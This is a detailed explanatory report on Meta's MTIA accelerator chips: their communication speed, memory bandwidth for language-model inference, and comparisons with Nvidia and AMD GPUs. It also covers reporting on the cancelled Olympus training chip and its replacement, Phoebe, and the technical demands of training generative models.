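Bland and colleagues do name the GPU, the H100, in their separate comparison of collectives. The MTIA 300's advantage was particularly clear with 16 or more chips, or with messages larger than 16 megabytes. They attribute this to its faster local network and the larger number of chips on that network. These results come from *MTIA-3*, Meta's 2026 conference paper on the MTIA 300, which also compares the two chips on various workloads. The paper's title supports the view that the "MTIA v3" in Meta's tests of AI-written kernels was the MTIA 300.

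### Where the H100 is faster

The H100 tended to perform better on small messages, plausibly because of the MTIA 300's fixed delays. At 940 gigabytes a second, a 100-kilobyte transfer takes about 0.1 microseconds, but the chip's control core takes 2.9 microseconds to dispatch a piece of work and a message engine takes another 1.1 to process even a minimal one. A 16-megabyte transfer takes about 17 microseconds, so the same delays matter less.

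This weakness should do little harm to the training jobs that Bland and colleagues examined, because most of the collectives in those jobs were medium-sized or large. It matters more for inference, where messages are often small. Meta's engineers have developed two ways to reduce the delay, partly to prepare for later MTIA chips.

One method lets the processing elements send requests directly to the network interfaces. In tests within a rack, AllReduce and AllToAllv took less than 6 microseconds this way. However, communication is less separate from computation, because the processing elements have to do part of the communication work.

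The other is to schedule a collective early and have it wait until the processing elements signal that their data is ready. In one example, a collective appeared to run for 123 microseconds, but it spent most of that time waiting for a calculation to finish and delayed the calculations by only 31 microseconds.

### How much faster is the whole of training?

Communication is only one part of a training step, so making it 3.9 times faster speeds up training by less than that. If communication took up 30% of each step on the GPUs and the rest of the step took the same time on both chips, the MTIA 300 would complete a step about 1.3 times as fast. If communication took up 50%, it would be about 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the GPUs already did some of that communication while calculating.

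At Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Meta claimed in August 2026 that the MTIA 300 matches GPUs at a competitive total cost of ownership, according to ServeTheHome's live report. The report does not name the GPU or give the costs.

The claim of parity with GPUs is hard to reconcile with the other reported speedups. If communication takes 30% of a GPU's training step and the MTIA 300 communicates almost four times as fast, it would have to take about 32% longer on the remaining work to match the GPU's total time. But ServeTheHome also reports a speedup of more than 1.8 times in both the forward and backward calculations. The claims probably refer to different models, operations or GPUs, or "parity" may describe a minimum rather than an average, so they do not give a reliable figure for total training speed.

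Meta could still benefit from equal speed if the chip costs less. The chip may also improve training in ways that a speed comparison doesn't measure. Meta says the fast network lets it exchange numbers in more precise formats, which use more bytes. Each MTIA 300 also has its own CPU, which can take over some of the optimiser's calculations.

A training job loses time between steps as well. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Trehan, 2026) describes recommendation training on thousands of GPUs, where the largest jobs originally spent only 50% to 60% of their time learning from new data. Much of the rest went to tasks such as starting up, compiling software, saving progress and recovering from interruptions.

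If a job spent 55% of its time on training steps, making those steps 1.3 times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.14 times as fast. Software improvements can recover much of the other 45% without a new chip. Trehan reports that the largest job now spends 85% of its time on useful training on GPUs, after changes such as reusing compiled code and saving progress in the background.

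## What does generative AI inference demand, and how do the newer chips meet it?

A language model reads nearly all of its parameters for every token it produces, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The MTIA 200 was too slow at this even for two small Llama models. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use HBM, which gives them 45 to 135 times the MTIA 200's bandwidth. On paper, the MTIA 400 is slightly ahead of the main GPUs that Nvidia and AMD introduced in 2025, but the MTIA 450 will have to compete with a much faster generation of GPUs. There is no public evidence that any of Meta's generative products runs on MTIA yet, and there appear to be no independent measurements of the three newer chips.

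### The products and the chips behind them

Meta's best-known generative product is the Meta AI assistant, which uses the Muse Spark model. *Infrastructure Explained*, a June 2026 Meta press release, gives the example of a person asking the assistant aloud for vegan restaurants and getting a list, short descriptions and a map within seconds. Meta also offers advertisers tools that write text and create images for their ads. Coburn and colleagues described these tools in 2025 as based on Llama.

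The newest product is Muse, a personal agent that can carry out tasks for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). About a quarter of them use it every day, mostly for shopping, according to *Meta财报带来惊喜* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese report on the same earnings call. In October Meta also released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model (Meta, 2026). Meta charges developers for access to its models and to a coding agent.

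Meta trained the Muse models on Nvidia GPUs in Prometheus, a huge computing cluster in Ohio that *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes. A company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, so this does not show which chips run Muse for users. But MTIA chips are unlikely to be doing so yet. The MTIA 200 is unsuitable for large language models, Meta uses the MTIA 300 to train recommendation models, and it has not confirmed any live use of the MTIA 400. The known runs of language models on MTIA are tests, including those on the first MTIA 450 samples in September.

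### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a parameter once and use it for every token. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to go through the whole model again for each new token.

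Coburn and colleagues tested both phases on the MTIA 200 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The chip had to produce the first token within 600 milliseconds and each later token within 60 milliseconds, or about 17 tokens a second. It met the limit for the first token but was too slow on later ones.

A short calculation explains the result. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 14 gigabytes:

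- **Prefill:** a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 14 trillion operations. At the MTIA 200's peak rate, this takes about 79 milliseconds.
- **Decode:** the chip has to read 14 gigabytes for each token. At 204.8 gigabytes a second, this takes about 68 milliseconds.

The arithmetic for one output token takes about 0.08 milliseconds, so the chip spends almost all of the decode phase waiting for data. Even perfect software could not have met the 60-millisecond limit with 16-bit parameters.

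The MTIA 200's large SRAM helps little here. Its 256 megabytes can hold less than 2% of the model, and the chip needs the rest before it returns to the same parameters for the next token. With a recommendation model, the chip can reuse parameters across hundreds of posts in a batch, but it can't do this for a single conversation.

Coburn and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. Prefill was acceptable, but decode was again too slow, as expected for a 16-gigabyte model that needs at least 78 milliseconds per token. They report that LPDDR bandwidth limited both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. They do not give measured times for either model.

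Storing the parameters in 8 bits would have reduced the minimum for Llama 2 7B to 34 milliseconds, within the limit, but might have made the answers worse. Splitting the model between two chips would have had a similar effect, but the chips would have had to exchange results in every layer, and the MTIA 200 has no fast network for this. Coburn and colleagues give the lack of such a network as one reason the chip is unsuitable for larger models such as Llama 3 70B, whose 140 gigabytes of parameters don't fit on one chip.

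The following table repeats the decode calculation for the newer chips, with one conversation and 16-bit parameters. All the times are theoretical minimums.

| Chip | HBM or LPDDR bandwidth | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 200 | 0.2 TB/s | 68 ms | 78 ms | Does not fit |
| MTIA 400 | 9.2 TB/s | 1.5 ms | 1.7 ms | 15 ms |
| MTIA 450 | 18.4 TB/s | 0.8 ms | 0.9 ms | 7.6 ms |
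| MTIA 500 | 27.6 TB/s | 0.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.1 ms |

### Why serving many people at once still takes bandwidth

At 1.5 milliseconds per token, a chip generates about 650 tokens a second, more than any chatbot user needs. The extra speed lets many people share the chip. In each step, the chip can read the parameters once and use them to generate the next token of every conversation in a batch.

But each conversation also has its own data. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens at every step, the model stores intermediate results for them in a key-value cache. Llama 2 7B stores 8,192 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of 2.1 gigabytes, which the chip has to read for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce the amount read per conversation, because conversations don't share a cache unless they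 begin with the same text.

With Llama 2 7B in its memory, an MTIA 400 has room for about 130 such conversations. Each step then reads the full 288 gigabytes, which takes about 31 milliseconds, and the chip produces about 4,200 tokens a second in total. That is about seven times the roughly 570 it could produce with only one conversation, and memory bandwidth still limits the output.

Newer models have smaller caches. Llama 3 8B, for example, stores a quarter as much per token. But conversations are getting longer, especially with agents that read web pages and documents as they work. Lee and colleagues say that Prometheus allows longer context windows than were practical before, so a model can take more text into account.

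Most image generators refine a whole picture over a series of steps, applying their parameters to many parts of it at once. This resembles prefill, so the image tools for advertisers probably depend more on arithmetic speed than the text tools do.

### MTIA 400: a chip for both kinds of model

The specifications below come from The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* and Tom's Hardware. The last two rows were calculated from these specifications using each module's design power.

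| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 9.2 TB/s | 18.4 TB/s | 27.6 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384–512 GB |
| MX4 arithmetic (quadrillion FLOPS) | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| MX8 arithmetic (quadrillion FLOPS) | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion FLOPS) | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 31 ms | 16 ms | 14–19 ms |
| Bandwidth per watt | 7.7 GB/s | 13.1 GB/s | 16.2 GB/s |

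**Faster arithmetic** removes a bottleneck in prefill. A 1,000-token prompt for Llama 3 70B needs about 140 trillion operations. A chip with the MTIA 200's arithmetic rate would take at least 790 milliseconds to do them, which is over Meta's limit for the first token. An MTIA 400 could do them in 47 milliseconds.

Each of the MTIA 400's two compute chiplets has 48 processing elements in an eight-by-six grid, plus a spare row, according to ServeTheHome. The chip has only a third more elements than the MTIA 300, 96 in total, but its 16-bit arithmetic rate is five times as high. Each element must therefore do almost four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second, mainly because it has more multiplication units.

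**Faster main memory** makes the chip less dependent on its SRAM. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Meta gave the MTIA 400's HBM bandwidth as 9.4 terabytes a second, slightly above its March figure, and its SRAM bandwidth as five times the MTIA 200's, which would be about 13.5 terabytes a second. The SRAM is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as the HBM, whereas on the MTIA 200 it is 13 times as fast as the LPDDR. A model whose activations overflow the SRAM should slow down much less on the MTIA 400 than the ads model that lost 90% of its throughput on the MTIA 200.

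**MX4 arithmetic** reduces both the data to read and the time to process it. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, far too few for all of a model's parameters, so MX4, like MX8, uses a shared scale factor for each block of values. For example, the available values range from about −0.09 to 0.09 with a scale of 1/64, and from −48 to 48 with a scale of 8. The standard version has an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 values, so each value takes up 4.25 bits on average.

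In MX4, Llama 2 7B shrinks from 14 gigabytes to 3.7, and the minimum decode time on an MTIA 400 falls from 1.5 milliseconds to 0.4. The chip also performs four times as many operations a second in MX4 as in 16-bit. However, MX4's lower precision can make answers worse, so engineers may have to keep sensitive parts of a model in a larger format.

A scale-up domain of 72 chips is meant for models that are too big for one chip or too slow on it. Meta puts four chips in each tray and connects all 72 with Ethernet links that give each chip 1.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Together the chips have about 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Each layer can also be split across the chips, so that each chip reads only its own part of the parameters.

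Llama 3 405B, for example, needs 810 gigabytes of memory for its parameters at 16 bits each. Three MTIA 400s can hold them, but would take at least 29 milliseconds to read them from memory for each token. With 64 chips, the reading takes only 1.4 milliseconds. But the chips typically add up their partial results twice in each of the model's 126 layers, so they exchange data 252 times per token. If each exchange takes 6 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.5 milliseconds, which is more than the reading takes. If each takes 30 microseconds, they add 7.6 milliseconds and cancel out much of the benefit of using more chips.

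**Caches for embedding tables** keep the chip useful for recommendation. ServeTheHome reports that the MTIA 400 has two types of embedding cache, but explains only the host embedding cache, which keeps the most popular parts of huge tables close to the chip. The name suggests the full tables are in the server's main memory. Without such a cache, Meta's 2-terabyte HSTU ranking model would fill the HBM of seven MTIA 400s. Meta could use fewer chips by caching the popular rows and leaving rarely used ones in cheaper memory. This works only if most lookups find their data in the cache, because the connection to the server is much slower than HBM.

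The MTIA 400 also adds dedicated hardware for gather operations, which helps with both kinds of model. A gather collects values from scattered places in a table, and HSTU needs it to take the time and order of a person's actions into account. On the MTIA 200, Coburn and colleagues had to improvise a gather by loading the tables piece by piece into a small memory meant for other calculations. The MTIA 400's hardware can gather 64 values in a single clock cycle.

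### Mixture-of-experts models and small messages

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. In a conventional Transformer, each layer has a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many networks, called experts. A small router scores each expert for the current token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters without using most of them for any one token.

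Suppose a layer has 256 experts and the router chooses eight for each token. With one conversation, the chip reads only about 3% of the experts' parameters per token. With 100 conversations, if the router chose at random, about 96% of the experts would receive at least one token, and the chip would have to read the parameters of them all. But each expert would process only about three tokens, so the chip would do little computation with the parameters it had loaded.

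For an MTIA 400 to use its full MX4 arithmetic rate, each expert would need about 350 tokens per step. In this example, that means about 11,000 conversations at once. One chip could not hold that many, but 72 chips could hold about 150 each. Each chip would store a few of the experts and process the tokens sent to those experts from all the chips.

This arrangement requires two AllToAll exchanges in every layer, one to send token data to the experts and one to return the results. The messages are small. With 32 conversations per chip and 8,000 one-byte numbers per token, each chip sends about 2 megabytes in total, or 28 kilobytes per receiving chip. At 1.2 terabytes a second, sending the full 2 megabytes takes 1.7 microseconds.

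Any fixed delay in each exchange therefore slows generation considerably. A model with 60 such layers needs 120 exchanges for each token. If starting and finishing an exchange takes 6 microseconds, the delays add up to 0.7 milliseconds per token. At 50 microseconds, they add up to 6 milliseconds. The chips can't easily avoid the wait, because the router cannot choose experts until the attention step is complete, and the next layer needs the experts' results.

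Bland and colleagues achieved roughly the 6-microsecond figure on the MTIA 300 when the processing elements contacted the network directly. This method also lets a single kernel both calculate and communicate, so the chip does not have to launch a separate program for each exchange. But they took the measurements on racks of 16 chips, and delays may be longer among 72.

### MTIA 450: more bandwidth and faster attention

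The MTIA 450's most important change is its doubled HBM bandwidth, the bottleneck in decode. In the example with 130 conversations, the time per step would fall from 31 to 16 milliseconds, so users would get answers about twice as fast. The chip could not hold more conversations, because its memory is still 288 gigabytes.

Meta also raised the MX4 arithmetic rate by 75% to speed up the feed-forward part of mixture-of-experts models. This helps when each expert has many tokens, as in prefill with long prompts or when many chips pool the conversations they serve. An expert needs about 300 tokens per step to use the MTIA 450's full MX4 rate. During decode with few conversations, memory would still limit the chip's speed, so the extra arithmetic would make little difference.

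New hardware for attention addresses another bottleneck, a function called softmax. When a model compares a token with earlier ones, it gets a score for each. Softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to one, which requires an exponential for every score. Matrix units don't compute exponentials, so softmax can limit the speed of a chip that accelerates only matrix multiplication.

If each attention head, one of the parts of the model that make these comparisons, works with lists of 128 numbers, each score takes about 512 operations of matrix multiplication. At 3.5 quadrillion operations a second, the MTIA 450 could process almost 7 trillion scores a second, and it would also need to calculate an exponential for each one. Softmax was already difficult on the MTIA 200, where Coburn and colleagues had to coordinate five steps across several of the chip's units to make it fast.

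Meta says the new hardware also relieves bottlenecks in FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention. For an 8,000-token prompt, the full grid of scores would have 64 million entries per attention head. FlashAttention works through this grid in small blocks and keeps running totals, so the chip never has to write the whole grid to its main memory. This saves bandwidth, but it puts softmax inside a tight loop where any slow step delays the rest. Meta has not said how much faster its hardware makes this loop.

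The MTIA 450 can also combine different low-precision formats in one calculation, for example 4-bit parameters with 8-bit activations, without first converting them in software. On the MTIA 200, such conversions used up part of the time that 8-bit arithmetic saved. Meta has added its own number formats and says they preserve the quality of models' answers, but it has not published the formats or any accuracy tests.

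### MTIA 500: more memory

The MTIA 500 has another 50% more HBM bandwidth than the 450, again to speed up decode, and 43% more MX4 arithmetic. It also has up to 80% more memory, which helps with long conversations and large models. A conversation of 100,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B's cache size, for example, would need about 52 gigabytes. An MTIA 450 could hold five of these alongside the model, and an MTIA 500 with 512 gigabytes could hold nine. (Llama 2 itself cannot handle such long conversations, but newer models can.)

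The extra memory alone does little to increase the number of tokens produced per second. When filled with 4,000-token conversations, the 384-gigabyte version could serve about 176 people at once and produce a token for each of them every 14 milliseconds. The 512-gigabyte version could serve about 237 people, but would need 19 milliseconds per token because it has more data to read. Both would produce about 12,700 tokens a second. The larger version is more useful for models that take up much of the memory and leave little room for conversations.

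Meta also mentions further hardware acceleration and new number formats for the MTIA 500, but gives no details. ServeTheHome reports that the chip will focus more on scaling, following an industry trend towards scale-up domains of more than 72 chips. Larger domains would help with very large mixture-of-experts models, whose experts could be spread over more chips.

### Running models with vLLM

Serving a language model requires software to receive requests, group them into batches and manage the key-value caches. vLLM is a popular open-source program for this. Engineers mainly use it with GPUs, but Meta has written a plugin that lets vLLM run on MTIA.

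The plugin substitutes MTIA kernels for important operations, including FlashAttention and a step that rescales a layer's values. PyTorch's compiler can convert the rest of the model for the chip. Meta can therefore keep using vLLM's scheduling features instead of building its own.

One of these features is continuous batching. In a simple batch, a request that finishes after 20 tokens may leave its slot empty until another request's 500-token answer is complete. With continuous batching, vLLM gives the slot to a new request as soon as the short answer ends.

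vLLM can also separate prefill from decode, so that one group of chips processes prompts and sends the key-value caches to another group, which generates the answers. When the same chip handles both phases, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Transferring the 2.1-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would take about 2 milliseconds at 1.2 terabytes a second. Meta could in principle use chips with high arithmetic throughput for prefill and the MTIA 450 for decode, but it has not announced such a plan.

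The plugin may also explain how engineers could run models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on the MTIA 450 as soon as the first samples arrived, though neither Abdullahi nor Meta says which software the engineers used. Meta has not published the plugin's speed on any model, so it is unclear how much tuning a new language model needs.

### Do the chips match commercial products?

Meta said in March that the MTIA 400's performance was "competitive with leading commercial products" and that the MTIA 450's HBM bandwidth was much higher than theirs. It did not name the products, so the next table compares the chips with the ones it likely meant and with newer rivals.

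The B200 figures come from gentic.news' *GPU & Accelerator Comparator*, the MI350X figures from AMD, and the MI400 figures from Mujtaba's *AMD’s Next-Gen Instinct MI400 Accelerator Doubles The Compute To 40 PFLOPs*. Nvidia announced the figures for Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation, in January 2026.

| Chip | Timing | HBM bandwidth | HBM capacity | 4-bit arithmetic (quadrillion FLOPS) |
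|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | 8 TB/s | 192 GB | 9 |
| AMD MI350X | 2025 | 8 TB/s | 288 GB | 9.2 |
| MTIA 400 | Manufacture planned from September 2026 | 9.2 TB/s | 288 GB | 12 |
| AMD MI400 | Launch planned for 2026 | 19.6 TB/s | 432 GB | 40 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Launch planned for 2026 | 22 TB/s | 288 GB | 50 |
| MTIA 450 | First half of 2027 | 18.4 TB/s | 288 GB | 21 |
| MTIA 500 | End of 2027 | 27.6 TB/s | 384–512 GB | 30 |

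The claim about the MTIA 400 is reasonable for March 2026. The chip has 15% more bandwidth than the B200 or the MI350X and can do about a third more 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia's B300, an updated B200, has the same bandwidth as the B200, 8 terabytes a second, but it can do about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, more than the MTIA 400.

The claim about the MTIA 450 was also true when Meta made it, since the chip has 2.3 times the B200's bandwidth. But Meta was comparing a chip for 2027 with products already on sale. The MI400 has about 7% more bandwidth than the MTIA 450 and Rubin about 20% more, and both can do roughly twice as much 4-bit arithmetic. Lee and colleagues wrote in October that Rubin systems would arrive at Prometheus soon, so Meta will probably have them before the MTIA 450.

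The MTIA 500 has more bandwidth than both of these rivals but less 4-bit compute. Nvidia and AMD have also announced new generations for 2027, so its bandwidth lead may not last long either.

Meta's argument that GPUs have too much arithmetic for inference fits the B200 better in 16-bit formats than in 4-bit formats. In 16-bit formats, the B200 can perform about 281 operations for every byte it can read, compared with 190 for the MTIA 450. In the 4-bit formats Meta recommends for inference, the ratios are almost equal, at about 1,125 for the B200 and 1,141 for the MTIA 450. Rubin and the MI400, with over 2,000 operations per byte, fit Meta's description better.

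Specifications like these are theoretical peaks, and actual speed depends on software, networks and batch size. InferenceX, an independent benchmark, measures how quickly chips run language models. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* describes the benchmark's hardware, which includes Nvidia and AMD GPUs. There appear to be no published results for MTIA, and outside testers would need Meta's cooperation because they cannot buy the chips. StorageReview's *Meta’s MTIA Roadmap* describes the MTIA 450 and 500 as the first large-scale tests of whether chips designed mainly for inference can keep an advantage over GPUs.

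Meta does not need the fastest chip, however, if its own is cheap enough. Abdullahi describes MTIA as designed for general-purpose inference rather than applications that need extremely fast responses. According to 信報's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, a September report from Hong Kong, Song expects the new chip to do more work per watt and per dollar than Nvidia's processors. Published figures offer some support for the per-watt claim, since the MTIA 450 has about 64% more bandwidth per watt than the B200. Meta has not published the chip's cost, so outsiders can't check the per-dollar claim.

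财联社 reports that Zuckerberg expects the cost efficiency of Muse's computing to improve tenfold within a year. New chips could contribute, but replacing a B200 with an MTIA 450 at the same cost would improve bandwidth-limited work at most 2.3-fold. The rest would have to come from cheaper hardware, better software or more efficient models.

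## What did Susan Li say about training, and what has followed?

Susan Li said in March 2026 that Meta expected and hoped to use its custom chips for more than ranking and recommendation, and eventually to train AI models. Meta was already moving recommendation training to the MTIA 300, so the AI models she meant were very probably large generative ones. The Information had reported in late February that Meta had cancelled Olympus, its most advanced training chip. Meta's plans since then have centred on inference, and there is no public evidence that it has trained a large generative model on MTIA.

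### Li's remarks on 4 March

Li was speaking with Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak at the bank's technology conference, according to Platform Aeronaut's *META Morgan Stanley TMT 2026* (2026). Meta had recently signed large deals with outside chipmakers, and Bloomberg reported her remarks as a sign that the company still had ambitions for its own chips.

Li said that ranking and recommendation were "where we have started" and where Meta had "rolled out custom silicon at the most scale." She said Meta expected and hoped to extend the chips to other work. According to Benzinga (2026), Meta plans to use the chips more widely over time, including processors that can eventually train future AI models.

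Li's remark about training was a cautious statement of intent. Neither Bloomberg nor Benzinga reports a date, chip or particular model for it.

Some websites misquote Li. The quotation in GMT8 Press' *Meta plans to develop its own chips* (2026) seems to have been translated into Chinese and back into English. It has "sorting" where Li said "ranking", probably because the usual Chinese term covers both. It also makes Meta's recommendation chips sound like an experiment, although Meta had hundreds of thousands of chips in production.

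### Which kind of training?

At Meta, "training" could mean training recommendation models, for which the company designed the MTIA 300, or training large generative models such as Muse Spark.

Li had already said on Meta's earnings call of 28 January that the company would extend MTIA to its "core ranking and recommendation training workloads" in the first quarter. By 11 March, the MTIA 300 was in live use for this training. It would have been odd for Li to present the same plan as a distant hope on 4 March, when it was due by the end of that month.

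The case isn't quite conclusive, because the phrase "future AI models" comes from journalists' summaries. The two kinds of model are also converging. On the July earnings call, Li described work on recommendation systems built around language models (Meta, 2026). Meta had used recommendation data to continue pre-training a large model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and found that the model's results improved predictably with scale. Training such a model would place the same demands on a chip as generative training, even if the model were then used to recommend Reels. Li did not say which chips Meta had used.

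### The first training chip

Meta's plan to train models on its own chips was at least a year old when Li spoke. In March 2025, two sources told Reuters that Meta had begun a small test deployment of its first in-house training chip, according to Interaksyon's *Meta begins testing its first in-house AI training chip* (2025). Meta planned to increase production if the test went well.

The chip was probably an early MTIA 300, which Meta calls its first chip optimised for recommendation training. Meta had the MTIA 300 in live use a year later. According to Fortune's *What we know about Meta's first in-house AI training chip so far* (2025), Meta's executives wanted to train models on the company's own chips by 2026, starting with recommendation systems, then generative products such as the Meta AI chatbot. Meta met the goal for recommendation roughly on time, but in 2026 Li was still hoping to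 train generative models on the company's chips.

In September 2025, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mark Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with the pace of Meta's chip work and that the company was looking for outside help. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* includes this report and a Meta spokesperson's reply that the work was "progressing quickly." Meta bought Rivos, a start-up founded by former Apple engineers that was developing AI chips and CPUs but had not yet mass-produced any.

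Reuters was blunter in its story on the March 2026 roadmap, reporting that Meta has had some success with inference chips but "has struggled" to make one for generative training (LexisNexis, *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*, 2026).

### What happened to Olympus

The reports about Olympus go back to The Information, a technology news site. *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026) summarised its first account on 27 February, in which the site reported that Meta had dropped its most advanced training chip because of design problems and was turning to a simpler one.

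Some retellings are confused. Bloomingbit's *Meta signs AI chip deal with Google after Nvidia and AMD* correctly names Olympus as the cancelled chip but describes Meta's whole MTIA plan as halted. Two weeks later, Meta published a roadmap with four MTIA chips, one of them already in use. Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* reports that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, also told investors that the relationship with Meta was getting stronger. Tan had good reason to be reassuring, because Broadcom makes money from MTIA, but the roadmap is evidence that the programme as a whole continued.

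The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* gave a longer account on 12 June, based on interviews with 11 current and former employees. Several said Meta had planned to build Olympus largely around Rivos's designs and to train its biggest models on it. Meta stopped the project after the acquisition closed. The purchase had closed about six months before the article, so Meta must have made this decision between roughly December 2025 and late February 2026, before Li spoke at the conference. Her remarks therefore suggest that Meta still wanted to train models on its own chips after it stopped Olympus.

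*Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, a SemiAnalysis article (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), attributes the cancellation more specifically to a package and surrounding system whose design was too aggressive, and to software that was far from ready.

They also explain why Meta wanted Rivos's technology, whose programming model was closer to an Nvidia GPU's than MTIA's was. Researchers who train generative models often try new operations, and most of them write their code for GPUs. A chip that worked more like a GPU could have made switching easier for them.

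Meta has instead kept its existing architecture for every generation up to an MTIA 600, according to Ma and colleagues. Meta's March roadmap did not include that chip.

### Phoebe, the smaller replacement

Meta replaced Olympus with a project called Phoebe, which The Information describes as suitable only for smaller training jobs. Meta then removed or cut back several of Phoebe's features. In May it laid off about 125 of the 450 people who had come from Rivos, including some working on Phoebe.

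The schedule has also slipped, though reports differ on how far. Two people told The Information that Meta had postponed finishing the design from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. Six weeks later, Ma and colleagues reported that the design would be finished in 2028 and that some people at Meta believed the project could eventually be cancelled. Either Meta had delayed the design again or the two outlets' sources had different information.

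Meta expected to finish designing the MTIA 500 around October 2026 and to deploy it at the end of 2027, about 14 months later. At the same pace, Phoebe would reach data centres in the summer of 2028 if Meta finished the design in the second quarter of 2027, and in 2029 or early 2030 if it finished in 2028.

A Meta spokesperson told The Information that the chip programme was "executing strongly". The spokesperson said that AI models were changing so fast that Meta had to "regularly evolve our silicon roadmap", and that changing a chip's features during development was standard practice in the industry. In these comments, the spokesperson defended how Meta makes decisions but neither confirmed nor denied that it had cancelled Olympus.

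Almost everything known about Olympus and Phoebe comes from unnamed people, including former employees, some of whom may have left on bad terms. But two outlets with their own reporting agree that Meta cancelled Olympus and started Phoebe, and Meta's public plans are consistent with this. The claims about Phoebe's future are weaker because Meta can still change its decisions.

Both outlets also blame Meta's performance reviews, which take place every six months and reward quick, visible results. A chip takes years to develop, so an engineer could do good work through several reviews without a product to show. This pressure might do less harm to the MTIA 450 and 500, which build on an existing design, than to a new kind of training chip.

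### Why generative training is harder than inference

The roadmap Meta published on 11 March, a week after Li's remarks, has no chip dedicated to training generative AI models. Meta wrote only that the MTIA 450 and 500 could support such training "as needed", and that the four new chips would "lay the groundwork" for it.

Training a model takes more memory, more precise numbers and far more arithmetic than running it. The following calculations use Llama 3 405B, whose parameters take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

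Inference mainly requires memory for the model's parameters, at two bytes each. A common training method also stores a gradient for each parameter (two bytes), a more precise copy of the parameter (four bytes) and two running averages that the optimiser uses to calculate the next change (eight bytes). That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes in total. Three MTIA 400s could hold the model for inference, but training would take at least 23.

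When a model only answers a question, the chip can discard most of a layer's activations (the results it calculates) as soon as the next layer has used them. In training, the chip uses them again when it works backwards through the model to calculate the gradients. Llama 3 405B passes 16,384 numbers per token into each of its 126 layers. Storing just these inputs takes about 4 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, and each layer produces other results too. Engineers often save memory by discarding some activations and recalculating them later, which adds to the arithmetic.

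Training changes each parameter by a tiny amount many thousands of times, and a coarse number format can lose these changes. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 rounds back to 1. After a thousand such additions, a parameter that should be 2 would still be 1. This is why training keeps a more precise copy of the parameters. Inference does not change the parameters, so even 4-bit formats can be good enough.

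Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference, because training also includes a backward calculation. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 36 trillion trillion operations. One MTIA 400 would need 385 years at its peak 16-bit rate, while 10,000 chips running at 40% of that rate would need about 35 days.

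Those 10,000 chips would fill about 139 racks. If each rack holds one copy of the model and works on its own share of the text, the racks have to add up their gradients in every step before updating the parameters.

The amount of data is manageable. Each chip would handle one seventy-second of the gradients, about 11 gigabytes, and send almost twice that in an AllReduce. The MTIA 300's network between racks carries 200 gigabytes a second, so at that speed the transfer would take about 0.11 seconds, while the arithmetic for a step of 16 million tokens would take over three seconds. The MTIA 400's network between racks is slower, but the chips could do part of the exchange while they were still calculating.

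Reliability could be the bigger problem. All the racks have to wait for the slowest one to finish each step. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. When a chip fails, a training job usually has to stop, replace it and go back to the last saved state, whereas a service that answers questions can send new requests to other chips. Meta has experience of this from training recommendation models on thousands of GPUs, but the largest MTIA training job it has described in detail used 256 chips.

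### The MTIA 400's format for training

Meta has nevertheless given the MTIA 400 at least one feature for training. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Meta presented an 8-bit number format for training in which each 16-by-16 block of values shares one scale factor, according to ServeTheHome. Standard MX8 uses blocks that are lines of 32 values.

The square shape probably helps because training uses each grid of parameters in two directions. The chip multiplies a layer's inputs by the grid to make a prediction, then works backwards by multiplying the gradients by the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. If 32 values along a row share a scale, the swap puts them in a column, where that scale no longer fits the way the chip does the multiplication. The chip would have to convert the values again or keep a second copy. A square block is still square after the swap, so one copy can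 serve both calculations.

An unusually large value forces a coarser scale on the rest of its block, so it reduces the precision of 255 other values in a block of 256, compared with 31 in a block of 32.

The MTIA 400 can do twice as many operations a second in MX8 as in 16-bit formats. If the square format runs at the MX8 rate, the 35-day job above would take at best about 18 days. The real saving would be smaller, because the more sensitive parts of training usually run in more precise formats.

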